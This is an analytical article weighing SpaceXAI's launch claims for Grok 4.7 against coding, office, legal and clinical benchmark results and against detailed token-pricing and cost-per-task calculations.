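| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 41.7% | $8.23 | $19.74 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh | 37.7% | $4.40 | $11.67 |
| Opus 5, max | 46.6% | $11.95 | $25.64 |
| Opus 5, low | 40.7% | $4.87 | $11.97 |
| Fable 5.1, max | 51.8% | $17.28 | $33.36 |
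| Fable 5.1, medium | 46.8% | $7.05 | $15.06 |
| Fable 5.1, low | 45.1% | $5.44 | $12.06 |

Grok 4.7 matches Opus 5 at max for half the cost, as SpaceXAI advertises, but most of its saving over rivals disappears when they run at lower, less expensive settings. Fable 5.1 at medium scores about the same as Grok 4.7 at xhigh and costs 17 percent more. At low, Fable 5.1 costs less per task than Grok 4.7 at xhigh and scores only 1.2 points lower.

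SpaceXAI's more careful claim, that Grok 4.7 is "at the frontier in price-performance", holds among the five models on its chart. In Cursor's table, no setting of Fable 5.1, Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Sonnet 5 matches the score of any Grok 4.7 setting at the same or lower cost. But the claim fails for Grok 4.7's low setting when GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model that SpaceXAI's chart leaves out, is included. Luna at max scores 35.9 percent for $1.03 per task, a higher score at a lower cost than Grok 4.7 at low.

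Cost per solved task can mislead a buyer because it favours settings that solve the easy tasks cheaply and fail the rest. Grok 4.7 at low costs $4.77 per solved task, the lowest of its four settings, but fails two tasks in three. The cost of each additional solved task is often more useful. Over 100 tasks, moving from Grok 4.7 at xhigh to Fable 5.1 at max costs $1,127 more and solves five or six more tasks, or about $205 for each extra one. That is expensive for a routine fix but very cheap when the fault would otherwise take an engineer a day.

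By early November, Claude Opus 5.5 at medium had scored 52.5 percent on the same test at $2.91 per task. That was six points higher than Grok 4.7 at xhigh, at about half the cost. Claude Sonnet 5.5 at high scored 47.8 percent at $1.20 per task.

### Why the cost per task moved so much

Results from CursorBench 4.1 support the complaint that Grok 4.7 costs more to use than Grok 4.6, though results from version 4.0 seem to contradict it. On version 4.0, Grok 4.7 cost about the same as Grok 4.6 or less at every setting. For version 4.1, the next release, Cursor changed the instruction-following problems and gave agents more time. On that version, Grok 4.7 at xhigh scored 48.6 percent at $10.19 per task, compared with 44.3 percent at $5.26 for Grok 4.6. At the high setting, Grok 4.7 cost $6.88 per task and Grok 4.6 cost $4.28.

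Output tokens can't explain the jump in cost. Cursor counts 70,141 tokens per task for Grok 4.7 at xhigh on version 4.0, which would come to only 42 cents even at the full output price. Almost all of the $6.01 must therefore be for input, mainly the history sent again at each of the 88 steps. On version 4.1 the model took 110 steps, an increase of 25 percent, but its cost rose by 70 percent. The most likely reason is a change in how much of the history was billed at the cheaper rate for stored text, though Cursor doesn't publish the breakdown.

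The cost per task on one version of CursorBench is therefore a poor basis for a budget. The result on version 4.1 better matches the increase Artificial Analysis found on its own tests.

### A test with the same owner as the model

Cursor grades CursorBench and also helped train Grok 4.7, one of the models tested. Cursor says on its product page for the model, *Présentation de Grok 4.7*, "We trained Grok 4.7 jointly with SpaceXAI". When SpaceX's purchase of Cursor closed on 14 August, Cursor said it would "help make Grok the world's most useful AI", in a post quoted by tbreak, a technology site. Cursor no longer fits the description "an unusually neutral judge", which Anthropic gave it in an article about Claude Fable 5 because it offered every major model alongside its own.

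The arrangement had already caused a problem with Grok 4.5, whose training data accidentally included an earlier snapshot of Cursor's codebase. Cursor disclosed this below its table for version 3.2. Many CursorBench tasks come from that codebase, so the snapshot may have contained some of the answers. Cursor said this gave Grok 4.5 an advantage of unclear size and that it had removed the data for future models. According to handyai's *Model Drop*, Cursor also withdrew CursorBench from the Grok 4.5 launch materials.

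The removal should protect Grok 4.7 because it has a new base model. It may not protect Grok 4.6, which builds on Grok 4.5, because deleting a file from the training data doesn't undo what an existing model has already learned from it. Cursor's version 4.0 table has no warning about either model.

Grok 4.7 could also have an advantage on CursorBench even if no answers leaked. SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.6 partly on anonymized records of people working in Cursor. If it did the same for Grok 4.7, the model was trained on the kind of terse request that CursorBench uses. That would help Cursor's customers, who write similar requests, but a firm that gives its agents detailed written specifications might benefit less.

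There is some evidence that Cursor hasn't tilted the test towards Grok. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 tops CursorBench at $2.81 per task, far below rivals* (2026) reported that on 21 August Musk celebrated Grok 4.6's first place on version 3.2. At xhigh it scored 70.8 percent, 0.8 points ahead of Opus 5 at max. On version 4.0, which Cursor introduced while SpaceX owned it or shortly before, Grok 4.6 trails Opus 5 by 5.2 points. A company trying to favour its owner's model probably wouldn't have chosen those tasks. The drop could mean that Grok 4.6's training data included some of the older answers, or that the model is weaker on long problems.

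Other tests offer a rough check on whether Grok 4.7 has a home advantage on CursorBench 4.0. It leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 4.6 points on CursorBench 4.0 and by less than one point on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but trails it by 1.7 points on DeepSWE. A modest home advantage could explain this pattern, but so could chance or a real difference between the kinds of work tested.

### The missing OpenAI model

The launch table omits GPT-6 Astra, although it was already on sale. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported on 9 September, 12 days before Grok 4.7 came out, that Astra tied with Fable 5.1 for first place on its coding agent index at about 60 percent of the cost. This suggests that Astra would have been as strong a rival as Fable 5.1 in the table's coding rows.

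Cursor's tables for CursorBench still listed no GPT-6 models in early December, which may be because Cursor lacked access to them. OpenAI had announced in August that it would cut Cursor off. IDC (2026), a market research firm, wrote that the conflict between Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was shaping the market for coding agents. It suggested that Anthropic may have kept supplying Cursor because it wanted access to SpaceX's computing power. CursorBench's coverage could therefore depend on which competitors are willing to let a SpaceX company use their models.

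That explanation doesn't work for DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench. Artificial Analysis tested Astra on a version of each for its index, so outside results existed. SpaceXAI also charted Astra's scores on other kinds of work.

### DeepSWE: a three-way tie

DeepSWE consists of 113 long software engineering tasks. Version 1.1 keeps the tasks from version 1.0, updates their environments, and checks each agent's finished code in isolation. SpaceXAI reports 71.0 percent for Grok 4.7, 72.7 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 70.0 for Fable 5.1 and 65.2 for Grok 4.6.

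The three leading models on DeepSWE are within 2.7 points of one another, or about three of its 113 tasks. The results support the claim that Grok 4.7 is competitive, but they can't show which of the three is best. DeepSWE is also the launch table's only like-for-like coding comparison of the two Grok models, because both ran at high effort. Grok 4.7 scored 5.8 points higher than the earlier model, which is six or seven more tasks solved.

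The conditions of a run can affect a score as much as a new model does. Handyai reported that Grok 4.5 scored 62.0 percent on version 1.0 when its provider ran the test, but 53 percent on version 1.1 in a neutral run. That nine-point drop is larger than Grok 4.7's gain over Grok 4.6.

### Terminal-Bench: a large gain and a large gap

Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives an agent a terminal and a complex job to finish. Its 66 tasks cover software, machine learning, science, operations, security, hardware and media, according to Artificial Analysis. They include "live-database-cutover", "payments-pipeline-fix" and "satb-audio-transcription". Automated tests determine whether the agent has passed.

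Terminal-Bench 2.1 had become too easy to separate the best models. On that test, handyai lists Grok 4.5 at 83.3 percent, GPT-5.5 at 83.4 and Fable 5 at 84.3. On version 4.0, SpaceXAI reports 57.9 percent for Fable 5.1, 38.0 for Grok 4.7, 37.3 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 20.3 for Grok 4.6.

Cursor's product page gives Grok 4.7's score as 37.6 percent, though it cites the same launch announcement as its source. The lower number is probably a correction, because all four scores on Cursor's page fit a whole number of successes in 330 attempts, which would be five at each of the 66 tasks, and 38.0 percent does not. If this is right, Grok 4.7 beat GPT-5.6 Sol by one attempt, with 124 successes (37.6 percent) to 123 (37.3 percent).

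Grok 4.7 nearly doubled Grok 4.6's score, a gain too large for the change in effort settings to explain. On CursorBench 4.0, moving Grok 4.6 from high to xhigh effort added only one point. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Artificial Analysis ran Grok 4.6 at xhigh and got 18 percent, slightly below SpaceXAI's figure at high. Fable 5.1 still completes about three tasks for every two that Grok 4.7 completes.

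Cursor has argued that this kind of test is a poor measure of everyday programming. Jain objected that Terminal-Bench's "puzzle-style tasks", such as finding the best chess move from a picture of a board, didn't match what developers ask agents to do. The objection predates version 4.0. It still fits tasks like transcribing a choir recording, which is unusual work for a programmer, but it applies less to tasks like repairing a payments pipeline. It also doesn't help SpaceXAI much, since the company chose the test for its own launch table.

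### The Coding Agent Index

Artificial Analysis runs agents itself and averages their scores on three equally weighted tests. According to its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, each entry is a model in a particular harness, with three attempts at every task. An attempt scores zero if it involves cheating, runs out of time or ends in a safety refusal.

When Grok 4.7 came out, the index was at version 1.5, which combined DeepSWE v1.1, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and SWE-Atlas-QnA, a set of 124 questions about how a codebase works. A SWE-Atlas-QnA answer counts only if it meets every item on the grader's list. Artificial Analysis' *Grok BuildとOpencode* reports scores of 65, 18 and 58 for Grok 4.6 at xhigh in Grok Build, an average of 47.

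Grok 4.7 scored 73, 33 and 63, for an index of 56, according to second-hand reports. These numbers are less certain than Grok 4.6's, but they are consistent with one another and with results Artificial Analysis published later. If they are right, more than half of the nine-point rise came from Terminal-Bench.

Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which had shared first place on 9 September, would still have been ahead of Grok 4.7. SpaceXAI's table lists Fable 5.1 at about 70 on DeepSWE and 58 on Terminal-Bench, and Artificial Analysis later measured it at 66 on the codebase questions. Those three scores average about 65, nine points above Grok 4.7's reported score. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 54 in the Opencode harness. It had beaten Grok 4.6 by seven points, mostly on terminal tasks, but Grok 4.7 would have narrowly passed GLM-5.3.

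### Results from outside testers in November

Artificial Analysis made the index harder in the autumn. In October, version 2.0 replaced DeepSWE with FrontierCode v1.1, which tests whether a maintainer would accept the agent's changes to real open-source projects. Version 2.1, released in November, added a newer edition of that test, the 132-task FrontierCode-AA 2.0, and Terminal-Bench 4.1, which keeps the tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0 but checks them more reliably. In late November, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Code vs. Grok Build* put Grok 4.7 at 42.

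| Agent | Index | FrontierCode | Terminal-Bench 4.1 | Codebase questions | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, high | 58 | 49 | 64 | 62 | $7.51 |
| Opus 5.5, max | 58 | 44 | 65 | 66 | $12.61 |
| Fable 5.1, max | 52 | 33 | 58 | 66 | $11.70 |
| Grok 4.7, xhigh | 42 | 30 | 32 | 63 | $15.35 |
| Haiku 5.5, max | 30 | 23 | 32 | 34 | $2.25 |

Grok 4.7 is close to Fable 5.1, the rival in its launch table, in two of the three columns, trailing by three points on both changes a maintainer would accept and codebase questions. Terminal work accounts for about four-fifths of the ten-point difference in the index. SpaceXAI's claim to be competitive with September's leading models therefore holds up for reading code and making contained changes, but not for long terminal jobs.

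The harness probably doesn't explain the ten-point gap. The Claude models in the table ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and Grok 4.7 ran in Grok Build. Artificial Analysis also ran two other models in both tools, and their scores differed by only three or four points, in opposite directions. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 39 in Claude Code and 35 in Grok Build, while GPT-6 Luna scored 22 and 25.

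Grok 4.7's terminal score is also about six points, or roughly four of the 66 tasks, below the one SpaceXAI published, while Fable 5.1's is unchanged. Artificial Analysis's rules on cheating, time limits and refusals may explain some of the difference, and so may ordinary variation between runs.

The results support the price claim least. Grok 4.7 cost 31 percent more per task than Fable 5.1 at max, despite much lower token prices, because it processed 17.1 million tokens per task compared with Fable 5.1's 6.7 million. It was also no faster, taking 36.6 minutes per task compared with 36.3. On CursorBench 4.0, the same Fable 5.1 setting had cost almost three times as much as Grok 4.7. Grok 4.7's savings in coding therefore depend heavily on the task and can't be assumed for long agent runs without a trial.

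SpaceXAI's best-supported coding claim is that Grok 4.7 improves on Grok 4.6. Grok 4.7 scored higher on all three launch tests, including at equal effort where that comparison exists. Artificial Analysis's terminal scores also rose, from 18 for Grok 4.6 to 32 for Grok 4.7, although the two scores come from different versions of the test.

Newer models had also passed Grok 4.7 by November. Artificial Analysis' *Grok Build vs. Kimi Code CLI* lists Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, at 49, and Fable 5.2 scored 48 even at low effort, for $2.49 per task. Some of the cheap models that beat Grok 4.7 on CursorBench are weaker competitors than that result suggests. Claude Haiku 5.5 at max scored 48.4 percent on CursorBench for $1.12 per task, two points above Grok 4.7 at less than a fifth of the cost. But it finished 12 points behind Grok 4.7 on Artificial Analysis's index, largely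 because it answered only about half as many of the codebase questions correctly.

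## Results on office, legal, engineering and clinical work

On AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, Grok 4.7 scored just below Claude Fable 5.1. SpaceXAI's launch table lists Elo ratings of 1,657 for Grok 4.7, 1,678 for Fable 5.1, 1,546 for Grok 4.6 and 1,487 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Only the differences between Elo ratings are meaningful.

### Office projects with thousands of files

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* describes 91 tasks across four simulated projects in fields such as data science, product management and corporate strategy. Each project covers several weeks of work and includes a large collection of chat exports, spreadsheets, interview transcripts, emails and board papers. The agent has to find the relevant information and produce a finished spreadsheet, presentation or memo. In a public sample project about due diligence, the checks a buyer makes before a deal,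 one deliverable is a market overview.

According to Artificial Analysis, the agent works offline, can take up to 500 turns per task and can't ask anyone questions. Each task is a separate run, and later tasks may start from reference files that are the same for every model, so an agent's mistake in the first week doesn't affect its work in the fourth. The test therefore measures single assignments well but can't show whether Grok 4.7 could manage a month-long project.

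AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google grade the submissions, so Grok 4.7 can't gain from a judge that favours its own family's style. One judge checks a submission against a list of pass-or-fail criteria, such as whether it used the right evidence and reached the right conclusion. Others compare two models' submissions for the same task and pick the one with the better analysis or the more professional presentation.

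The checklist judge can pass an invented figure that has a specific, well-formed citation, unless the checklist covers that figure. The judge receives the submission but not the source files, and its instructions are to assess a citation by whether it is present, specific and well formed.

### From Elo points to expected wins

A model rated *d* points above another is expected to win 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their comparisons. Grok 4.7 is rated 21 points below Fable 5.1, so *d* is −21 and its expected share of wins is 1 / (1 + 1.13), or 47 percent. It is rated 111 points above Grok 4.6, which gives an expected share of 65 percent.

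Some of these wins come from checklist results rather than a judge's preference for one document over another. Artificial Analysis converts the checklist results into matches and combines them with the ratings for analysis and presentation. Version 1.1 of the test also accounts for judges sometimes picking the wrong winner. For example, if a judge got one comparison in ten backwards, a true win share of 65 percent would appear as 62 percent.

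The launch scores almost certainly came from Artificial Analysis, which keeps the tasks private. Its ratings have changed slightly since then. In early December it rated Fable 5.1 at 1,669 (±8), nine points lower than in the launch scores. Grok 4.7 was not in the top 15, where Claude Opus 5 was last at 1,653. The same nine-point drop would have put Grok 4.7 at 1,648, just below the cutoff. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 1,811, which implies it would beat Fable 5.1 in about 69 percent of comparisons.

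Grok 4.6's rating also changed, from the 1,577 that Artificial Analysis gave it in August to 1,546 in SpaceXAI's September table. Version 1.1 uses a new method to fit the ratings, which probably explains the difference.

### Better analysis, weaker presentation

According to second-hand reports of the AA-Briefcase results, Grok 4.7's analysis is much better than Grok 4.6's, but its presentation is worse. If those reports are accurate, SpaceXAI's claim that the model is "better at creating documents and presentations" is only partly right.

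A combined rating can hide such a split. Suppose the three parts had equal weight, and Grok 4.7 gained 250 points for analysis and 100 on the checklist but lost 17 for presentation. The average gain would be 111 points, the same as the real one. That result would suit a manager who puts every slide into the company template anyway, but would be less useful to someone who wants to send the file straight to a client.

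The same reports put the cost per task at about $9.30 for Grok 4.7 and $17.79 for Opus 5, which makes Grok 4.7 48 percent cheaper. These figures are less certain than the ratings, but it is plausible that Grok 4.7 costs less. In August, Artificial Analysis found that Grok 4.6 took about 53 turns per task, compared with 103 for Opus 5, and used a quarter as many input tokens. Its token prices were also lower, so it should have cost well under half as much as Opus 5. If the reported costs are right, Grok 4.7 has lost some of that advantage, which might be expected because it was trained to work longer.

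### GDPval: a wider range of jobs

GDPval is a set of tasks that OpenAI based on the work of 44 occupations in nine industries. In Artificial Analysis's version, an agent with access to a command line and the web attempts 220 of these tasks and produces the files each one calls for. A panel of AI judges then compares pairs of submissions without being told which model made them. The 220 tasks average only five per occupation, so a good overall rating doesn't establish that a model is good at, say, nursing paperwork.

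SpaceXAI's chart shows Fable 5.1 at 1,735, Grok 4.7 at 1,695, Grok 4.6 at 1,605 and GPT-6 Astra at 1,542. The table below converts the score gaps on both office tests into expected wins for Grok 4.7.

| Test | Opponent | Grok 4.7's lead in points | Expected share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Fable 5.1 | −21 | 47% |
| AA-Briefcase | Grok 4.6 | 111 | 65% |
| AA-Briefcase | GPT-5.6 Sol | 170 | 73% |
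| GDPval | Fable 5.1 | −40 | 44% |
| GDPval | Grok 4.6 | 90 | 63% |
| GDPval | GPT-6 Astra | 153 | 71% |

Grok 4.7 did clearly better than Grok 4.6 and slightly worse than Fable 5.1 on both tests, although it ran at xhigh effort and Grok 4.6 ran at high. These results support SpaceXAI's description of the model as comparable to other frontier models on such work.

The source of the GDPval ratings is less clear than for AA-Briefcase, because SpaceXAI doesn't say who ran the test and the tasks are public. The ratings use Elo, which suggests they come from Artificial Analysis's version of the test. Grok 4.6 is rated lower than it was in August, but that doesn't rule out this version, since a change of reference point would shift every model's rating equally.

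GPT-6 Astra's last place on SpaceXAI's chart, 63 points behind Grok 4.6, is harder to explain, because Artificial Analysis had it tied for first on coding that month. It may be weak at producing office files, or the test conditions may not have suited it. The lead over GPT-6 Astra needs an outside check more than any other lead SpaceXAI reports on office work.

### EEBench: electrical engineering

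EEBench tests agents on electrical engineering. Its makers have also examined OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Astra can take a circuit diagram and design a complete circuit board in KiCad, a free design program. This means placing the parts and drawing copper tracks between them until the design is ready for a factory. The scoring method matters because a board can connect every part correctly and still overheat or pick up interference. SpaceXAI doesn't describe the tasks it ran or how it scored them.

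Grok 4.7's reported score is 64.0 percent, compared with 56.4 for Fable 5.1, 53.0 for Grok 4.6 and 39.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lead over Fable 5.1 is one of Grok 4.7's best results. It is consistent with Musk's statement that SpaceX's engineering data went into the model, but nobody has shown that the data caused the lead.

All the evidence for Grok 4.7's EEBench results comes from SpaceXAI. The 25-point lead over OpenAI in the launch table is over an older model, since GPT-6 Astra reportedly scored higher than Grok 4.7. If higher effort added 7 points, as it did for Grok 4.6, only about 4 of the 11 points gained come from the new model itself.

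### The legal test and its all-or-nothing rule

Harvey, a company that makes AI software for lawyers, built the Legal Agent Benchmark to test whether agents can complete legal assignments. An agent receives a folder of documents and has to return finished work, usually as a Word file or spreadsheet. In one public example in Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, the agent has to review the contracts of a company that is up for sale and write a report for the deal team on the clauses that take effect when the owner changes or that restrict the transfer of a contract.

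AI judges count a task as a success only if the work meets every criterion on a list. Mercor's *Harvey LAB* describes a task with 57 criteria covering nine legal issues. An agent that meets 56 of them gets no credit. The rule is strict because a memo that misses one material issue can change the economics of a deal or force someone to redo the analysis.

Grok 4.7 leads the launch table, passing 19.6 percent of tasks, followed by Grok 4.6 with 15.8 percent, Fable 5.1 with 6.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 2.5. Because passing a task requires meeting every criterion, a model can fail most tasks while getting most of the work right. An agent with a 97 percent chance of meeting each of 57 criteria, independently of the others, would pass the whole task only 18 percent of the time. At 99 percent per criterion it would pass 56 percent of the time, and at 90 percent it would almost never pass.

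In Artificial Analysis's run, Grok 4.7 met 92.8 percent of the criteria, which would mean missing about four items on a 57-item list. A reviewing lawyer doesn't know in advance which four, so the draft may save writing time but not much checking time.

### Two outside runs of the legal test

Grok 4.7's legal score has better outside support than its other professional results. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), a ranking updated on 19 November, gives the model 18.3 percent on Harvey's 120 private tasks. A GPT model and a Claude model judged the results, and the score is the average of their pass rates.

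SpaceXAI's legal figures probably came from the same kind of run, because all four scores in its table fit a whole number of passes out of 240, the total when two judges each mark 120 tasks. If so, Grok 4.7 had 47 passes in SpaceXAI's table and 44 in Vals AI's. The second run wasn't an exact repeat, because Harvey had removed 17 unsolvable criteria and Vals AI had improved the harness.

Grok 4.7 ranked ninth of the 44 models, ahead of every Claude and GPT model. Gemini 4 Argon led with 27.1 percent at $10.55 per task, close to Grok 4.7's $10.75. Vals AI lists Muse Ember at 25.0 percent for 12 cents per task, so Grok 4.7 was no longer clearly good value for legal work by then.

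Artificial Analysis runs a stricter version of the test. Its judges also compare each piece of work with the source documents and give it zero if it contains a material hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader about something important. Grok 4.7 scored 9.4 percent on this version, at a cost of $8.20 per task. The table compares it with some other models that appear in both rankings.

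| Model | Vals AI pass rate | Artificial Analysis pass rate | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder Full | 23.3% | 13.1% | 95.5% | 0.62 |
| Qwen4 Max | 21.3% | 9.4% | 91.2% | 0.36 |
| Grok 4.7 | 18.3% | 9.4% | 92.8% | 0.74 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.3% | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.1% | 8.6% | 90.6% | 0.03 |
| Fable 5.2 | 5.0% | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 |

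The last three columns come from Artificial Analysis. Vals AI warns that the two sets of pass rates aren't directly comparable. Fable 5.2, for example, scores higher on the stricter test despite frequent hallucinations. Still, the hallucination rule is a likely cause of Grok 4.7's lower score. If material errors were spread randomly across tasks, with an average of 0.74 per task, about 48 percent of tasks would have none, and the rule would disqualify roughly half of the otherwise perfect work.

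A law firm might prefer GPT-6 Astra, which met slightly fewer criteria than Grok 4.7 but made one material false statement in about 33 tasks, where Grok 4.7 made about 24. A careful reader may notice an omission, but a confident misstatement of what a contract provides can go unnoticed until somebody relies on it.

Grok 4.7 is one of the three judges in this version, alongside GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis found little sign that the judges favoured their own work, and it averages their judgments to limit any bias. Vals AI used no Grok judge, so self-preference can't explain Grok 4.7's result there.

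DoNews' *Grok 4.7 在 Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 上排名第一* reported on 10 October that Grok 4.7 had taken first place on the stricter test, Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, ahead of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. By early December it was eighth, behind seven entries from models released in October or November, several of which were the same model at different effort settings. Grok 4.7 was narrowly the best of the September models. It led GPT-6 Astra by 0.8 percentage points, or about one task in 120, although SpaceXAI's table might suggest it was several times better.

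Fable's scores are another reason for caution about the size of the lead. Artificial Analysis reported a pass rate of 14.2 percent for Fable 5, the top score on the original version of its test, which had no hallucination rule. That is more than twice the rate SpaceXAI reports for the newer Fable 5.1. Vals AI's 5.0 percent for Fable 5.2 is much closer to SpaceXAI's figure for Fable 5.1. Small differences in tasks, judges and harness evidently have large effects when one missed criterion means failure.

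### HealthBench Professional: replies to clinical questions

HealthBench Professional has a simpler format, in which the model reads a conversation and writes a reply without searching files or building a document. Artificial Analysis's version has 525 conversations. GPT-5.4 scores each reply against a rubric and adjusts the score for length, which makes it harder for a model to gain points by padding its answer. SpaceXAI doesn't say whether it used the same grader.

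Grok 4.7 scored 56.7 percent in the launch table, behind GPT-5.6 Sol at 60.5 and Fable 5.1 at 62.1. It scored 8.2 points higher than Grok 4.6, again with more reasoning effort.

This score allows partial credit, so it doesn't mean that Grok 4.7 is almost three times as good at medicine as at law. On a 30-point rubric, a reply that earns 17 points gets 56.7 percent before the length adjustment. It could have lost the other points for not asking a follow-up question or for overlooking a dangerous drug interaction, so the average doesn't show whether replies were incomplete or unsafe.

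This result also comes only from SpaceXAI. The company chose which tests to publish and had no obvious reason to make its rivals look better, so its report that Grok 4.7 trails them is easier to believe than a claim that it leads would be. A hospital or software firm choosing among these three models for clinical questions would have little reason other than price to start with Grok 4.7.

### How often it gives false answers

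AA-Omniscience tests how well a model answers questions without looking anything up. Its current version has 3,000 questions, and a model can decline to answer. Grok 4.7 had 47 percent accuracy and a 29 percent hallucination rate on this test, according to Artificial Analysis figures that Cross relayed.

The 29 percent hallucination rate covers only the questions that Grok 4.7 failed to answer correctly. It measures how often the model gave a wrong answer to those questions instead of declining to answer. Out of 1,000 questions, Grok 4.7 would answer 470 correctly. Of the other 530, it would answer about 154 wrongly and mostly decline the remaining 376.

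Grok 4.7 therefore declines to answer most of the questions it doesn't know, but about a quarter of the answers it gives are wrong (154 out of 624). The questions are hard by design, so this share should be lower in everyday use. Letting the model search the web or read the relevant files should also help, although on the legal test it had access to the documents and still made about three material false statements for every four tasks.

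## What Grok 4.7 costs and how fast it runs

SpaceXAI kept Grok 4.6's token prices for Grok 4.7, including the higher rates for long prompts. A prompt is everything the model receives in one request, so an agent's prompt includes the whole history. xAI's developer *Release Notes* list these rates per million tokens.

| | Prompt under 200,000 tokens | Prompt over 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $2.00 | $4.00 |
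| Cached input | $0.50 | $1.00 |
| Output | $6.00 | $12.00 |

Cached input is the stored part of the history, such as the first 30 steps of a session when the model is on step 31.

Once a prompt reaches 200,000 tokens, the higher rate applies to every token in the request, not just those past the threshold. Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs release notes* (2026) recorded this rule in July, before either model came out. A prompt of 199,000 new tokens with a 5,000-token answer costs about 43 cents, and adding 2,000 tokens to the prompt raises the cost to 86 cents. The answer doesn't count towards the threshold, but when the model works as an agent, the answer becomes part of the history and counts in the next request.

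SpaceXAI also sells a fast variant with twice the output speed at twice the price. It is available only in Cursor and Grok Build, so companies building their own software on the public API can't buy it. For long prompts, the fast variant's price multiplier is 1.5 instead of 2. This probably applies to the higher long-prompt rate, in which case a long request costs $6 per million input tokens and $18 per million output tokens.

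Customers who need the model to run inside the United States can send requests to a regional address for 10 percent more, according to Digital Matters. That brings the basic rates to $2.20 for input and $6.60 for output.

### The break-even against rival models

A lower price per token saves money only if the model doesn't use too many more tokens than its rival. The table below shows how many times as many tokens as a rival Grok 4.7 can use before it costs the same. This multiple depends on the mix of input and output tokens, so the last two columns give the two extremes.

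| Rival | Input price | Output price | Break-even if all input | Break-even if all output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $5 | $25 | 2.5 times | 4.2 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, September | $4 | $20 | 2.0 times | 3.3 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | $5 | $30 | 2.5 times | 5.0 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 | $50 | 5.0 times | 8.3 times |

GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice because its listed price changed. Artificial Analysis listed it at $5 and $30 on 12 August, while SpaceXAI's launch table listed it at $4 and $20 on 21 September and did not explain the difference. OpenAI probably cut the price between those dates, since it had a newer flagship to sell and was competing on price that month. If so, SpaceXAI used the newer price even though it makes Grok 4.7 compare less favorably.

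Most single requests fall between the two extremes. A hard 2,000-token question that takes 30,000 tokens of reasoning and answer costs 18 cents on Grok 4.7. The same number of tokens would cost 76 cents on Opus 5, about 4.1 times as much. Summarizing a 100,000-token bundle of contracts in 2,000 tokens costs 21 cents on Grok 4.7 and would cost 55 cents on Opus 5, about 2.6 times as much.

Input usually costs less for agents because most of it is cached. *Grok 4.6 pricing 2026* (Kharisma, 2026) cites figures from OpenRouter, a model router, showing that 90.3 percent of the input tokens its users sent to Grok 4.6 were cached, which lowered the average input price to about 74 cents per million. The article dates from the day Grok 4.6 came out, so this is a very early sample.

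SpaceXAI discounts cached input by 75 percent. A rival with a bigger discount could close much of the price gap. For example, if Anthropic took 90 percent off, Opus 5's cached input would cost 50 cents per million tokens, the same as Grok 4.7's. In a recent run by Artificial Analysis, Grok 4.6 read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. For an agent with that ratio and 90 percent of its input cached, the break-even against Opus 5 at the discounted price would be 1.8 times, below even the all-input figure in the table.

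In Artificial Analysis's November coding runs, tokens cost an average of 90 cents per million for Grok 4.7 and $1.75 per million for Fable 5.1. At those rates, Grok 4.7 is cheaper only if it uses less than about 1.9 times as many tokens as Fable 5.1. It used about 2.6 times as many, so it cost more overall. List prices suggest that Grok 4.7 could use at least five times as many tokens before losing its price advantage. A larger cache discount for Fable 5.1 could explain part of the difference, and Grok's surcharge on long prompts could explain some of the rest.

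Above 200,000 tokens, the surcharge raises Grok 4.7's input price to $4 per million, the same as Sol's list price in September. If OpenAI doesn't charge extra for prompts of that length, Grok 4.7 has a lower list price than Sol only on output and perhaps on cached text.

Grok 4.7's price advantage over Claude Opus has probably narrowed since launch. Last Week in AI reported that Claude Opus 5.5 costs 40 percent less than Opus 5. If that cut applies equally to both rates, Opus 5.5 costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Grok 4.7 would then cost as much as Opus 5.5 on input if it used 1.5 times as many input tokens, and as much on output if it used 2.5 times as many output tokens.

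### One long session, below and above the line

Suppose an agent is working on the online shop's email fault, and each step adds 5,000 tokens to the history, 500 of which the model wrote. Everything except the newest 5,000 tokens is cached. The prompt reaches 195,000 tokens at step 39 and enters the higher band at step 40. If the session runs to 60 steps without compaction, the final prompt is 300,000 tokens.

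| | Steps 1 to 39 | Steps 40 to 60 |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $0.39 | $0.42 |
| Cached input | $1.85 | $5.15 |
| Output | $0.12 | $0.13 |
| Total | $2.36 | $5.69 |
| Average per step | $0.06 | $0.27 |

The whole session costs $8.05, and the last 21 steps account for 71 percent of it. The cost per step doubles when the higher price band begins, from 11 cents for step 39 to 22 cents for step 40, for almost the same work. The higher rates account for only half the cost of the last 21 steps. Those steps would still cost $2.85 at the lower rates, because each one sends such a long history.

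Cached input is by far the largest item. Artificial Analysis noted in August that it cost 30 cents per million tokens with Grok 4.5. SpaceXAI raised that to 50 cents with Grok 4.6 but left the headline prices of $2 and $6 unchanged. The first 39 steps would cost $1.62 at the old rate, so the increase makes them 46 percent more expensive.

A developer can avoid the higher price band by compacting the history earlier. If the harness replaces the first 30 steps with a 20,000-token summary, the prompt never passes 165,000 tokens and the 60 steps cost $3.41 in total, including writing the summary.

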